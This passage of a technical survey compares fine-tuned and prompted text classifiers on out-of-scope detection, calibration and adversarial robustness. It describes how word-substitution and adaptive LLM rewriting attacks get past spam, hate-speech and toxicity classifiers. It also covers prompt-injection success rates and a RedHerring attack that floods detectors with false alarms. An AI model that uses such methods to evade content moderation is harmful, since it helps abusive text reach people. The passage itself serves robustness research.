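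A detector can have a reasonable AUROC but a very poor FPR95. In *Trust The Typical* (2026), a detector based on the distance to nearby training texts had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.84 on toxic text, but its FPR95 was 81% to 94%. The energy score did worse on both measures.

### Distance to the training examples

Distance-based detectors use the vector h(x) that the network computes for a text. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, measured the distance to the nearest class:

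d(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average vector of the training examples in class c, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how examples vary around their class averages. The same deviation raises the score more in a direction where training examples vary less. If their standard deviation is 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another, moving 3 units from the average gives a score of 1 in the first direction and 36 in the second.

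The method needs access to the network's internal vectors and enough examples to estimate Σ. Five examples for each of 150 intents give 750 vectors, too few to invert Σ when each vector has 768 entries, as in RoBERTa-base. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) found that shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix, worked better than the ordinary estimate with five or ten examples per class.

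More examples do not help if the features do not distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.54, because the features that separated cats from trucks did not separate cats from dogs. Similarly, a bank's assistant might classify a question about rain as a balance request.

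Li and colleagues also argue that top probability does not distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. An ordinary bank request such as "My card is gone, can you move my money?" may get a low top probability because it fits two intents, while the rain question may get a high one even though it fits none.

### New meanings and new styles

The rain question is new to the bank's assistant in meaning, while a balance request in unfamiliar slang is new only in style. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, call the first semantic shift and the second background shift. They compared the top probability of a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier with the perplexity of GPT-2, a small language model that they fine-tuned on the familiar texts. Perplexity is high when a language model gives the words of a text low probability. The table shows AUROC out of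 100 for four of their 14 pairs of datasets.

| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Main change | Top probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News on five topics | News on 36 other topics | meaning | 78.9 | 60.2 |
| Encyclopedia entries, four classes | Encyclopedia entries, ten other classes | meaning | 88.8 | 75.4 |
| Sentences from movie reviews | Business reviews | style | 57.5 | 98.7 |
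| Inference pairs from photo captions (SNLI) | Inference pairs from several genres (MNLI) | style | 75.6 | 96.7 |

Top probability changes little with style because it depends mainly on the features that distinguish the labels, whereas perplexity depends on every word. But a new style isn't always a reason to reject a text. The movie-review classifier was right on 94.4% of the business reviews, compared with 93.8% on its own test set, so a detector based on perplexity would have rejected many texts that the model classified correctly.

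Top probability and perplexity can both fail on texts designed to expose a weakness. On HANS, the test of word-overlap shortcuts, top probability had an AUROC of only 55, because a model that uses a shortcut can be confident in wrong answers. Perplexity had an AUROC of 98 on HANS but only 20 on inference pairs with "and true is true" added five times. The repetition is easy to predict, so the altered texts had lower perplexity than the originals.

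The performance of distance-based detectors depends on whether they use vectors from before or after fine-tuning. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, found that vectors from the pretrained RoBERTa separated newsgroup posts from seven other datasets almost perfectly, with a Mahalanobis AUROC of at least 0.99, and that fine-tuning made the separation worse. But on news articles about topics absent from the training data, the AUROC was 0.55 with the pretrained vectors and 0.88 with the fine-tuned ones.

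Uppaal and colleagues explain that the pretrained model groups texts by source, while fine-tuning separates the classes within each source. A bank could therefore use pretrained vectors to detect pasted news articles, but would need fine-tuned ones to detect a banking request that its assistant doesn't support. Running both models would cover both cases but take more compute.

### Out-of-scope requests in CLINC150

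Larson and colleagues built CLINC150 to test whether classifiers can detect out-of-scope requests that resemble supported ones. It has 22,500 requests written by crowd workers, covering 150 intents in ten domains, such as banking, travel and cooking. Each intent has 100 requests for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. Another 1,200 requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing", are out of scope, and 1,000 of these are for testing.

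Some of the out-of-scope requests were workers' failed attempts at a supported intent, and others came from prompts about additional topics. Only about 69% of the requests that workers wrote for those prompts were out of scope, so the researchers had to check them against all 150 intents.

Larson and colleagues tried adding an "out-of-scope" class to BERT and, separately, rejecting requests when the predicted probability fell below a threshold. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) compared a fine-tuned RoBERTa with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. They gave Haiku the list of intents, with no worked examples, and allowed it to answer "oos" (out of scope).

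| Model and method | Correct on in-scope requests | Out-of-scope requests detected |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, extra class with 100 training examples (2019) | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT, extra class with 250 training examples (2019) | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| BERT, probability threshold (2019) | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| RoBERTa, extra class with 250 training examples (2026) | 96.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, zero-shot (2026) | 89.2% | 85.6% |

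Haiku's in-scope accuracy was 6.8 points lower than RoBERTa's, though Rodrigues and Vas describe the two as comparable. Overall accuracy was similar (88.5% for Haiku and 89.1% for RoBERTa), partly because out-of-scope requests make up 18% of the test set. At these error rates, Haiku would make fewer errors than RoBERTa only if more than about 20% of requests were out-of-scope. A bank might still prefer Haiku if acting on a misunderstood request does more harm than rejecting a valid one.

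The comparison also understates what a fine-tuned model can do. Podolskiy and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on in-scope requests alone and used Mahalanobis distance to detect out-of-scope ones. At a threshold that accepted 95% of in-scope requests, this method accepted 7.3% of out-of-scope requests, so it detected about 93%. Top probability accepted 12.5%. Rodrigues and Vas did not test either detector with RoBERTa, so their result does not establish that prompting is better at detecting out-of-scope requests.

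The choice of threshold may also explain some of the low early figures. Larson and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best validation score across all intents, with "out-of-scope" counted as one more intent.

An extra class for unfamiliar inputs works best when its training examples resemble the ones that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unseen" objects. It correctly classified bottles and cans as unseen but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

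Podolskiy and colleagues found that many of their detector's remaining errors on CLINC150 were out-of-scope requests that were close to a supported intent. For example, the detector accepted "read my friend's text message", which resembles the supported intent of sending a text. Some labels were also wrong. For instance, a request for today's weather forecast was labeled "out-of-scope", although the dataset's weather intent covers it.

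Prompting has a clear advantage when the list of intents changes. Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents into two sets of 75 and fine-tuned RoBERTa on one. It scored 96.8% on that set and 0% on the other, because it had no outputs for those intents. Haiku, prompted with the relevant list each time, scored about 94% on both sets.

Many smaller prompted models are much weaker. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 open models with up to 9 billion weights. The models averaged 46.8% on CLINC150, without having to detect out-of-scope requests.

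Requests from a live system were harder too. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) labelled 6,492 real requests using 42 intents. They gave Llama 3.1-8B each request with the three intents that a small classifier ranked most likely, and let it choose one or answer "out-of-scope". Without fine-tuning, Llama detected 40% of the out-of-scope requests.

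Zaera and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama using only in-scope requests. They made artificial out-of-scope examples by offering three wrong intents for a supported request. Detection of out-of-scope requests rose to 70%, and accuracy on in-scope requests rose from 77% to 86%. About half of the requests that Llama flagged as out-of-scope were in scope, both before and after fine-tuning.

### Calibration under shift

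To measure calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy, researchers usually sort predictions into bins by confidence and compute

Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Fine-tuning fits a model's confidence to texts from one source, and the same confidence may correspond to a different accuracy on texts from another. If Yuan and colleagues' Amazon classifier had kept an average confidence of 91% on tweets, its calibration error there would have been at least 41 percentage points.

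The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a constant T, which developers choose using held-out in-distribution examples. Suppose a classifier gives logits of (4, 1, 0) to many reviews and is right on 74% of them. Setting T to 2 lowers its confidence from 94% to 74%, which matches its accuracy. If the classifier is right on only 50% of the tweets with those logits, it needs a T of 5 for the tweets. That T would make its confidence on the reviews too low, so no single value works for both.

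Temperature scaling is even less suitable for out-of-scope texts. No label is right for them, so the confidence in each should be zero, but with three classes the highest probability cannot fall below a third.

Further training can improve calibration on one task and worsen it on another. Iqbal and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-9B with Nimble-9B, the same model plus an adapter trained to return probabilities for a list of options. Nimble was better calibrated on two intent datasets but worse on financial sentiment. Ganesh and colleagues likewise found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests, had inconsistent effects on calibration.

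### Abstention

A system that can hand requests to a person does not have to answer all of them. If a wrong answer is c times as bad as a hand-off, answering is better on average when the probability of being right exceeds 1 − 1/c. For an error ten times as bad as a hand-off, the threshold is 90%. This rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. When Iqbal and colleagues changed the class frequencies in financial news, excess risk at the confidence threshold grew by 2.5 points more for Jev, the commercial model with no task training, than for a fine-tuned DeBERTa.

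Raising the confidence threshold lowers both the error rate and coverage, the share of requests that the system answers. Suppose a bank's assistant receives 1,000 in-scope requests. It makes 12 errors on the 600 requests where its confidence is at least 95%, 30 on the 250 where it is 80% to 95%, and 60 on the remaining 150. The assistant also receives 100 out-of-scope requests, and any answer to these is an error. Its confidence is at least 95% on 40 of them and 80% to 95% on another 30.

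| Minimum confidence | Coverage, in-scope only | Error rate, in-scope only | Coverage with out-of-scope requests | Error rate with out-of-scope requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10.2% | 100% | 18.4% |
| 80% | 85% | 4.9% | 84% | 12.2% |
| 95% | 60% | 2.0% | 58% | 8.1% |

At the 95% threshold, the out-of-scope requests quadruple the error rate while coverage barely changes. Adding a detector as good as Podolskiy and colleagues' would reduce the error rate to about 2.5% and coverage to 52%, assuming it works equally well at every confidence level.

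A system can also hand inputs off to a larger model. In Zaera and colleagues' system, a small classifier handled the requests that resembled its training data and sent the rest to Llama. With a fine-tuned Llama, sending a moderate share of requests gave an F1 of 0.857, slightly better than the 0.850 from sending all of them. Without fine-tuning, F1 fell as more requests went to Llama, from 0.831 at the lowest share to 0.748 when Llama handled all of them.

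## Adversarial examples against text classifiers

When a spammer rewords a message until it passes a filter, the reworded message is an adversarial example as long as people would still call it spam. A customer who asks a bank's assistant about the weather is not trying to fool it, so the question is not an adversarial example.

A developer who wants to resist such edits needs weights θ that keep the loss low on the worst edit of each text:

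min over θ of E[max ℓ(f_θ(x′), y)], with x′ ranging over A(x)

As before, A(x) is the set of edited versions of x that preserve its meaning. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the loss on x alone, which does little to make the model classify the other members of A(x) the same way.

The objective for finding adversarial examples comes from research on images. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, write the altered input as x + δ, where δ is too small for a person to notice. An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph slightly, using the gradient of the loss to choose the direction of each change. Words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so an attacker working on text has to choose from a finite list of replacements, such as "slow" for "dull". Readers can see every edit, and a single word such as "not" can reverse the correct label.

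No simple measure of size therefore defines A(x), and researchers approximate it with lists of synonyms and automatic similarity scores. Even this approximate set is too large to search completely. If each word in a 20-word sentence has eight permitted replacements, the sentence has 9²⁰ versions, or about 12 quintillion. A successful attack proves that a harmful edit exists, but an attack tries only a tiny fraction of the versions, so if it fails, another may still find a harmful edit.

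### How attacks search for substitutions

Some attacks misspell words, add distracting sentences or paraphrase the whole text. The most common kind replaces individual words. TextFooler, a word-substitution attack from 2020 that researchers still use as a standard test, first estimates how much each word w contributes to the correct prediction:

influence of w = P(y | x) − P(y | x without w)

If a classifier gives a review a 95% probability of being positive, but only 60% when the word "powerful" is removed, the influence of "powerful" is 0.35. The attack tries replacing words with others of similar meaning, starting with the most influential words. It discards replacements that change the sentence too much, according to an automatic score, and keeps those that lower the probability of the correct label. It stops when the prediction changes or it has no words left to try.

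In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) give an example from a film review: "the result is a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking". An attack called A2T changed "powerful" to "emphatic" and replaced several other words. The new sentence is clumsy but still reads as praise.

### Success rate and accuracy under attack

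The attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that the attack turns into errors. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier still gets right. Texts that the classifier already got wrong count as wrong under attack too, so

accuracy under attack = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten models on 600 examples to detect gender bias in text. They then attacked the models with TextFooler, which needs only the classifier's output, and A2T, which also uses its gradients.

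| Model | Original accuracy | TextFooler: success rate | TextFooler: accuracy | A2T: success rate | A2T: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 76.8% | 61.8% | 29.3% | 25.4% | 57.3% |
| GPT-2-large | 78.0% | 66.7% | 26.0% | 25.4% | 58.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.7% | 73.8% | 21.2% | 26.9% | 59.0% |
| Gemma 2B | 78.8% | 78.8% | 16.8% | 36.2% | 50.3% |

TextFooler succeeded more often against Gemma 2B than against BERT, even though Gemma 2B has about 18 times as many weights. Turbal and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with LoRA instead of updating all its weights, so the difference may not be due to size. A2T was less effective than TextFooler against every model, even though A2T had access to the gradients.

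Accuracy under attack depends on both the classifier and the attack. Singh and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier of film reviews with three methods. Its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 59.8% under A2T, to 36.5% under BAE, and to 19.5% under their own method. Their method also changed the most words, about 21% compared with 12% to 14% for the other two.

Papers also define the attack success rate differently. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, give one formula that divides by all test texts and another that divides only by those the model classified correctly before the attack. For GPT-2-large under TextFooler, the first would give 52% and the second gives 66.7%. Either figure needs to be reported with the original accuracy, because a classifier that is usually wrong has few correct predictions for an attacker to overturn.

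### Whether altered texts keep their label

An attack succeeds only if the correct label stays the same, and automatic similarity scores are a weak check on that. In the film review above, BAE changed "powerful" to "short", which removes much of the praise. In another review it changed "tears" to "greed" and "melodrama" to "shame". BAE's altered film reviews still had an average similarity of 0.85 to the originals, on a scale where 1 is identical. Such scores compare vectors, and words that appear in similar contexts, as opposites often do, tend to have similar vectors.

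An edit can also change a fact without changing the label. In a news report about space tourism, A2T changed "Wednesday" to "Thursday". This makes the report false, but its topic is still science, so the edit is a fair test of a topic classifier, though not of a system that extracts dates. Singh and colleagues did not ask people to label the altered texts, so some of the errors they count may be reasonable answers to changed sentences.

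In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used language models to rewrite spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news so that other language models would misclassify them. When they inspected the results by hand, the rewritten hate speech and toxic comments often seemed less aggressive than the originals. Spam messages had often lost their links and phone numbers, and some fake news had gained invented scenarios. Another language model had rated all of these as similar enough to the originals. When Llama-3-70B did the rating, it gave high scores even to spam that kept only fragments of the original message.

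This matters most for hate speech and toxicity, where softening a text can change its label. If a third of the texts counted as successful attacks on such a task had become harmless, a reported success rate of 90% would mean a true rate of 60%. The inspection shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

### Why fine-tuned classifiers are exposed

Fine-tuning can leave a classifier dependent on a few words, because the training loss does not reward using more evidence than necessary. Suppose two classifiers score a review by adding a number for each word, and predict "positive" if the total is above zero. The review calls a film "warm", "funny" and "touching". The first classifier gives these words 0.2, 2.6 and 0.2, and the second gives each of them 1.0. Both totals are 3.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 95%.

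Now suppose each word has a rarer synonym that both classifiers score at −0.6, because it happened to appear in a few negative training reviews. Replacing "funny" lowers the first classifier's total to −0.2 and changes its prediction. The same edit lowers the second classifier's total only to 1.4, so the attacker has to replace another word. The two classifiers would be indistinguishable on held-out reviews that mostly used the common words.

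The news results fit this account. Singh and colleagues' strongest attack reduced BERT's accuracy on news topics from 95.1% to 73.2%, a much smaller drop than on film reviews. A news report usually contains many words that reveal its topic, while the verdict of a one-sentence film review may depend on only one or two. The news texts were also about twice as long, which gives the classifier more evidence but the attacker more words to change.

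More direct evidence came from a 2026 study that compared a language model fine-tuned for security work with the general model it came from, using both to classify computer commands. The security model did better on commands in their usual form, but it missed some rewritten malicious commands that the general model caught, even though the rewriting had not changed what the commands did. The researchers intervened on the network's internal activity and found that fine-tuning had made an existing mechanism depend more narrowly on particular tokens (words or pieces of words). A test set of commands in their usual form would have shown only the improvement. Checking that an edit preserves meaning is also easier for software, because the rewritten command either does the same thing or does not.

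Training a classifier on a related task first can make it more vulnerable to attack. Turbal and colleagues trained some models on 12,000 examples of a related task, such as detecting political bias, and then on the 600 examples of gender bias. For BERT, the extra stage barely changed accuracy (76.5%, compared with 76.8% without it) but raised TextFooler's success rate from 61.8% to 77.3%. Accuracy under attack fell from 29.3% to 17.3%. Across all combinations of tasks and attacks, the extra stage raised the success rate in 92% of cases for BERT and all cases for RoBERTa, but in only 42% for Phi-2, a larger model trained with LoRA. Turbal and colleagues suggest forgetting and shortcuts as possible causes but did not test either.

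### ChatGPT on a fixed adversarial test set

Wang and colleagues published an early and widely noticed study of prompted models in 2023. They tested ChatGPT and other models zero-shot on AdvGLUE, a collection of altered texts from older language benchmarks, and on the hardest part of ANLI, an inference dataset that people wrote to defeat models. The table shows the share of altered texts each model got wrong. Wang and colleagues call this the attack success rate, but their figures match the error rate, which also counts texts the model would have got wrong before the edit.

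| Task | Texts | ChatGPT | text-davinci-003 | DeBERTa-large | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 148 | 39.9% | 44.6% | 66.9% | 50.0% |
| Matching questions (QQP) | 78 | 18.0% | 55.1% | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 121 | 32.2% | 44.6% | 64.5% | 66.7% |
| Question and answer (QNLI) | 148 | 34.5% | 38.5% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Inference (RTE) | 81 | 24.7% | 34.6% | 60.5% | 50.0% |
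| Inference (ANLI) | 1,200 | 55.3% | 62.9% | 69.3% | 66.7% |

ChatGPT had the lowest error rate of the ten models on all six tasks, though it still got more than half of ANLI wrong. AdvGLUE's test set is not public, so Wang and colleagues used its development set, which has at most 148 texts per task. On the sentiment set, ChatGPT got 59 of 148 sentences wrong and the much smaller Flan-T5-L got 60 wrong. Each error rate has a standard error of about four percentage points. ChatGPT's leads on question matching and MNLI are large enough to be meaningful.

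A larger problem is that ChatGPT was not compared with any classifier fine-tuned for sentiment or for matching questions. DeBERTa-large and BART-large had been fine-tuned for inference, and Wang and colleagues used them on the other tasks without further training. DeBERTa-large did worse than guessing on sentiment, but this is little evidence of how well it would do after fine-tuning on sentiment. The results show that ChatGPT did better than other models used zero-shot, but they do not show whether prompting is more robust than fine-tuning.

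Contamination may also have helped ChatGPT on AdvGLUE, which takes its sentences from the GLUE benchmark. A model that remembers the original sentence and its label has an advantage on an altered copy. Wang and colleagues chose newer data for their separate test of distribution shift because ChatGPT might have seen all of GLUE. On product reviews from 2022, ChatGPT and DeBERTa-large tied with an F1 of 60.6.

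The method used to build a fixed adversarial set also favours some models over others. Suppose two models each misclassify 20% of a large pool of edited sentences, and their errors are independent. If the builders keep only the sentences that fool the first model, the first model will misclassify all of them and the second will misclassify 20%. Building the set against the second model would reverse the ranking, although the two models are equally robust. In practice, models share some weaknesses, so the difference is smaller but does not disappear.

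AdvGLUE consists of examples made by attacking older fine-tuned models. A low error rate on it shows that a newer model does not share those models' weaknesses, but an attacker who targets the newer model will look for different ones. The same limitation applies to comparisons of GPT-3 with RoBERTa on AdvGLUE.

### Attacks aimed at prompted classifiers

Sultana and colleagues compared an older attack with a new one on two prompted models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. The older attack, PromptAttack, follows fixed instructions such as adding typos or replacing words with synonyms. The new one adapts to each text and to the target model's answers. The table shows each attack's success rate on texts that the target model had classified correctly before the attack.

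| Task | PromptAttack on GPT-4o | Adaptive attack on GPT-4o | Adaptive attack on Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 1.0% | 51.5% | 63.5% |
| Other spam | 0% | 47.4% | 61.3% |
| Toxic comments | 0% | 75.0% | 86.0% |
| Fake news | 1.2% | 65.5% | 100% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 96.8% | 98.9% |

Testing GPT-4o only with PromptAttack would have made it seem almost immune to attack. The adaptive attack cost about seven cents per text on GPT-4o and didn't need the model's weights or probabilities. It also worked when the attacker used GPT-4o against Llama-3-70B, with success rates from 48% on spam to 93% on hate speech.

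Label changes probably inflate the highest figures, since the adaptive attack did best on hate speech, where the manual inspection found softened texts. Sultana and colleagues also tested the successful altered texts on other classifiers that had not been used to create them. Of the altered toxic comments that fooled GPT-4o, 68% also fooled a fine-tuned BERT classifier that had detected all the original comments. The two classifiers may share weaknesses, but some of the altered comments may also have stopped being toxic, in which case both classifiers were right to pass them.

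The spam figures are harder to dismiss. An attacker could put the missing links and phone numbers back, as Sultana and colleagues point out, although that might make the message easier to detect. Even if half of the successes on spam were invalid, the attack would still succeed against GPT-4o about a quarter of the time.

Prompted classifiers also face prompt injection, in which the text contains instructions meant to override the task. One such attack succeeded on 0% to 6% of texts with GPT-4o and on 38% to 100% with Llama-3-70B. Sultana and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI having trained GPT-4o to prioritize the operator's instructions over a user's. Ordinary fine-tuned classifiers with one output per class do not follow instructions, so they largely avoid this risk. The experiments do not show which kind of classifier is more robust overall, because Sultana and colleagues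 did not run the adaptive attack directly against a fine-tuned one.

### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on adversarial examples. In one experiment, Turbal and colleagues trained BERT on hate speech, political bias and gender bias in turn, with adversarial examples making up 10% of the data. At the end of training, the A2T attack's success rate was lower on gender bias than without the adversarial examples (26% compared with 33%), but slightly higher on hate speech (25% compared with 22%).

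Searching for new word substitutions throughout training is slow. FreeLB avoids the search by changing the vectors that represent the words, where gradients work as they do for images. If v is the sequence of word vectors for a text, the method approximates

min over θ of E[max ℓ(f_θ(v + δ), y)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner step looks for a harmful δ. It starts from a small random change, computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to δ, and moves uphill:

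δ ← δ + α · g/‖g‖

If δ becomes longer than ε, the method shortens it to that length. It repeats this inner step a few times. The outer step then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss, using the average weight gradient from all the inner steps. Each pass through the network supplies the gradients for both δ and θ, so FreeLB needs less computation than methods that calculate them separately.

This approach is limited because v + δ usually matches no real word. Resisting small movements in every direction does not guarantee resistance to a synonym, whose vector may be much farther away. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) compared defences for several models and tasks, using complete test sets. The next table shows its results for BERT on film-review sentences, including accuracy under two attacks. The training times are for RoBERTa on the same data.

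| Training | Original accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 6.6% | 28.1% | 1× |
| PGD, an older relative of FreeLB | 92.6% | 8.7% | 34.3% | 6.3× |
| FreeLB | 92.0% | 8.6% | 31.8% | 2.6× |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.2% | 15.5% | 39.4% | 1.2× |
| TTSO++ | 91.8% | 43.3% | 53.3% | 1.1× |

Training with FreeLB did not reduce accuracy on unaltered text, but TextFooler still overturned about 91% of the model's correct predictions. FreeLB also made little difference under ordinary changes of text source. It looks more effective on long film reviews. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) lists BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDb as 10.3% without FreeLB, 29.0% with it, and 45.3% with a later version, FreeLB++.

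The two best methods in the table do not search for adversarial examples at all. Label smoothing trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty. TTSO++ divides the logits by a temperature during training:

T = 10 + 0.5 · H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the prediction, which is highest when the model is most uncertain. For two classes it is at most 0.69, so T varies only between 10 and about 10.35. A fixed temperature of 10 did nearly as well, with 41.6% under TextFooler.

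Some of this gain may be an illusion. To assign a probability of 98% during training with T = 10, a two-class model needs a difference of about 39 between its logits. If the finished classifier computes its probabilities without dividing by T, the same logits give a probability that may round to exactly 100%. Removing a word then seems to have no effect, and TextFooler loses the signal it uses to choose words. Wang and Lin cite earlier work on this "illusion of robustness" and present the method as a remedy. But they ran the attacks with default settings, and a stricter test would let the attacker rescale the probabilities first.

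### Certified bounds

A certificate proves that no edit in a given set can change the prediction, so it does not depend on the skill of a particular attacker. Bouri and Saoud define the set as every combination of listed synonyms. Each word can stay as it is or change to one of up to eight nearby words, and the certificate for a text x requires

f(x′) = f(x) = y for every x′ in the set

Interval bound propagation (IBP) checks all combinations of word substitutions together. For each coordinate of each word vector, it records the lowest and highest values among the permitted words. It then calculates a range that contains each layer's possible outputs. If a layer computes Wx + b and its inputs lie within r of a centre c, its outputs lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. IBP certifies the text if the lower bound on the correct class's score is above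 the upper bound on every other class's score.

Interval arithmetic usually gives wider ranges than necessary. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic that treats the two terms separately gives a range from −1 to 1. This slack accumulates from layer to layer. To get useful certificates, developers have to train the network to keep its ranges narrow, which limits what it can learn.

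IBP considerably lowers accuracy on unaltered text. A small convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered IMDb reviews fell from 89.7% to 81.7% with IBP, while its accuracy under an attack called PWWS rose from 0.6% to 75.9%. For a recurrent network sorting questions into ten topics, accuracy on unaltered text fell from 74.7% to 54.3%. Both networks are much smaller than BERT.

The guarantee also covers only the listed replacements. A typo, an inserted sentence, a deleted word or a synonym missing from the list can still change the prediction. If the list contains words that aren't true synonyms, a certified prediction stays the same even when a replacement changes the meaning of the text.

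Bouri and Saoud's alternative limits how sensitive each output is to each input. If M_ij is the largest possible rate of change of output i with respect to input j, then

|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|

Suppose the correct class leads by 2 points and the bound allows neither score to change by more than 0.8. The lead is then at least 0.4 after any permitted edit, so the prediction can't change. Training adds the sum of all the M_ij to the loss as a penalty. On IMDb, the convolutional network kept its original accuracy (90.2%) and scored 76.3% under PWWS and 84.3% under another attack, PSO. Bouri and Saoud call the 84.3% "certified robust accuracy", but it is the accuracy that remained after one attack, and the accuracy that the bound guarantees could be much lower.

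*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) adds a penalty on how quickly the sensitivity itself changes. It reports 90.7% accuracy under PSO for a convolutional network on the ten-topic task, compared with 67.3% for the earlier method. However, the 90.7% counts only questions that the network classified correctly before the attack. Those were 63.3% of the total, so accuracy under attack across all questions is about 57%. If the 67.3% follows the usual definition, which counts all questions, as the 2025 paper indicates, the new method did worse on this measure.

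Randomised smoothing is easier to apply to large models. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a text, takes a vote, and uses the vote statistics to bound the effect of an edit. Bouri and Saoud list 84.4% accuracy for BERT with Text-CRS, a method of this type, on IMDb reviews under TextFooler attack, and 91.5% on unaltered reviews. However, every prediction requires many runs of the model, which reduces the compute saved by using a small classifier.

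### Attack detectors

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and flags suspicious texts for a person to check. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) tested three detectors on equal numbers of original texts and texts altered by PWWS. The first removes each word in turn and looks for unusual changes in the classifier's scores. The second replaces rare words, which attacks often introduce, with common synonyms and checks whether the classifier's confidence drops. The third adds a fixed disturbance to the input and flags the text if the predicted label changes.

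Their accuracy ranged from 55.5%, barely better than guessing, to 94.1%. It was highest on news topics, at 89% or more for all three. As with rare hate speech, even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms if attacks were rare.

An attacker can also deliberately make the detector raise false alarms. Rusert added words that triggered the detector but left the classifier's prediction correct, so that moderators would see repeated false warnings. They might then ignore the warnings or switch the detector off, which would help a later attack on the classifier. The attack lowered detectors' accuracy by 39 to 62 points on average, depending on the detector. A simple check of the classifier's confidence undid much of the damage without retraining either model.

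Detectors did much worse against fluent rewriting. Sultana and colleagues tested a perplexity-based detector with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of normal texts. It missed 91% to 100% of the texts from their adaptive attack, which read like ordinary writing. A language model asked to spot the altered texts did no better. It missed 95% to 100% of them and wrongly flagged 6% to 31% of normal texts, although the same approach caught every prompt injection without a false alarm.

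Another defence is to paraphrase each text before classifying it, which might undo a carefully chosen wording. In tests, this restored the correct prediction for 16% to 25% of the altered spam but for less than 5% of the hate speech and toxic comments. The paraphrasing model tended to remove hostile language, so the defence could hide the content that the classifier was supposed to find.

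## Why a model not fitted to the task may generalise better

Fine-tuning can teach a model shortcuts, distort its features and make it overconfident on unfamiliar texts. A prompted model skips this training, so it may avoid these problems. Brown and colleagues made this argument in 2020 when they introduced GPT-3. They wrote that the potential to exploit spurious correlations grows as models become more expressive and their training data narrower. Fine-tuning a very large model on one narrow dataset combines both risks, while prompting with worked examples has, in their words, "reduced potential to learn an overly narrow distribution".

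At that point the idea was a hypothesis. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3, so they had no direct comparison, and they acknowledged that prompting had so far given much worse results than the best fine-tuned models. They also claimed that zero-shot prompting avoids spurious correlations only if those correlations do not occur very broadly in the pretraining text.

In 2022, the developers of Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, argued that prompting can avoid overfitting to a narrow dataset because it does not update the model's parameters. They tested this on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes word-overlap shortcuts, and concluded that in-context learning does not automatically solve the problem.

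The full argument consists of three claims. A model whose weights stay fixed cannot learn the quirks of one dataset. Its pretraining covered far more kinds of text than any task dataset does. And a prompt only has to identify a task the model can already do.

### Learning from a prompt with fixed weights

Fixed weights seem to preserve a model's features. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama3-8B the same examples in the same order, either in a prompt or as fine-tuning data. The task was to sort pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 into two classes, "Baz" and "Rud", separated by a straight line. With 200 examples per class, the fine-tuned model's middle layers represented the inputs as two clusters pointing in opposite directions, one for each class. The prompted model's layers still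 distinguished individual inputs.

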